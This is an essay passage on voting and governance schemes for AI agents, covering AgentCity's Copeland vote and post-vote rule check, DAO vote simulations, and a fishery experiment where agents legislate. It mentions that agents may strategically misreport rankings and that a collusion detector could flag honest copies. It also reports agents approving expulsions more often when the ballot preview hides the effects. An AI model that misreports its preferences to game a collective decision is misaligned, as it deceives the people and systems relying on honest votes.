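Some researchers have designed whole legislatures for AI agents. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes the most elaborate one, for agents with different owners. A proposal needs at least five sponsors. The agents see evidence about past performance, take a straw poll, discuss the proposals in random order and then rank them all. An automatic check tests the winner against rules that only humans can change. Software then turns the approved proposal into a contract, and a last check confirms that the contract matches the proposal.

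The vote uses Copeland's method, which picks the option that beats the most rivals in head-to-head comparisons. With honest rankings, this never selects a dominated option, because any option that everyone prefers to it beats it and every rival it beats, and so scores higher. In the migration example, A and B each beat two rivals, while C and D each beat one. The method therefore rules out D but leaves A and B tied. Ruan and Zhang's tie-breaking rule, based on each option's worst defeat, doesn't break this tie, because A and B each lost once by two votes to one.

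Some versions of Copeland's method need an explicit dominance check. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes one such version, by Ge and colleagues, for cases where only some rankings of the options are possible. Their rule never places a dominated option above one that everyone prefers to it.

AgentCity checks the winning proposal against the fixed rules after the vote. If the proposal fails, the agents may be left with the default, even if they all preferred a permitted option on the ballot. Screening the proposals before the vote would avoid this.

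Ruan and Zhang accept that agents will sometimes have something to gain by misreporting their rankings, and hope to make them lose more by doing so. Their system checks for groups of agents with suspiciously similar rankings. But copies of the same model may submit similar rankings simply because they agree, so the system could flag honest voters. The paper's only reported results come from small pilot studies with five agents and a simplified version of the contracts.

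*From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) describes a smaller council of AI delegates with different roles, such as defining the problem or suggesting new possibilities. A forced-decision procedure ensures that the discussion ends, and the council keeps a record of dissent. The record would help identify dominated outcomes if dissenters had to name the option they preferred.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports a larger test, in which Capponi and colleagues had AI agents vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, online organizations whose members usually vote with digital tokens. The agents' votes agreed closely with the original results. This shows that the agents can imitate human voters, but if some of the original results were dominated, the agents would have reproduced those too.

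*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) provides the best evidence on agents governed by their own laws. Groups of five agents shared a simulated fishery for up to 12 rounds. They could propose laws as short computer programs, preview the effects, and adopt them by majority vote. When there were enough fish for everyone, no one starved in 52.5% of groups without laws and 75.0% of groups with them, though this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When there were too few fish, the figures were 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

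In the harshest setting, agents often proposed laws expelling some members to save the rest, but usually voted them down. It is hard to say whether those votes were Pareto failures, because that depends on whether the expelled agents would have starved anyway. A shared reserve of 100 units of food worked better, raising the success rate to 27.5%. All five agents survived in ten of the 11 successful runs. Like the package deal between X and Y, the reserve gave the group an option in which nobody had to lose.

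Rehm also found that the form of the ballot could matter more than the content of the law. In a separate test, agents approved an expulsion 8.3% of the time when the preview named the agent to be expelled. They approved the same expulsion 54.7% of the time when it would happen only in a later round, so that the preview showed no effects. Most still mentioned the expulsion when they explained their votes. The same effect could distort the final vote in a dominance check, so the ballot should show the consequences of both options in equal detail.
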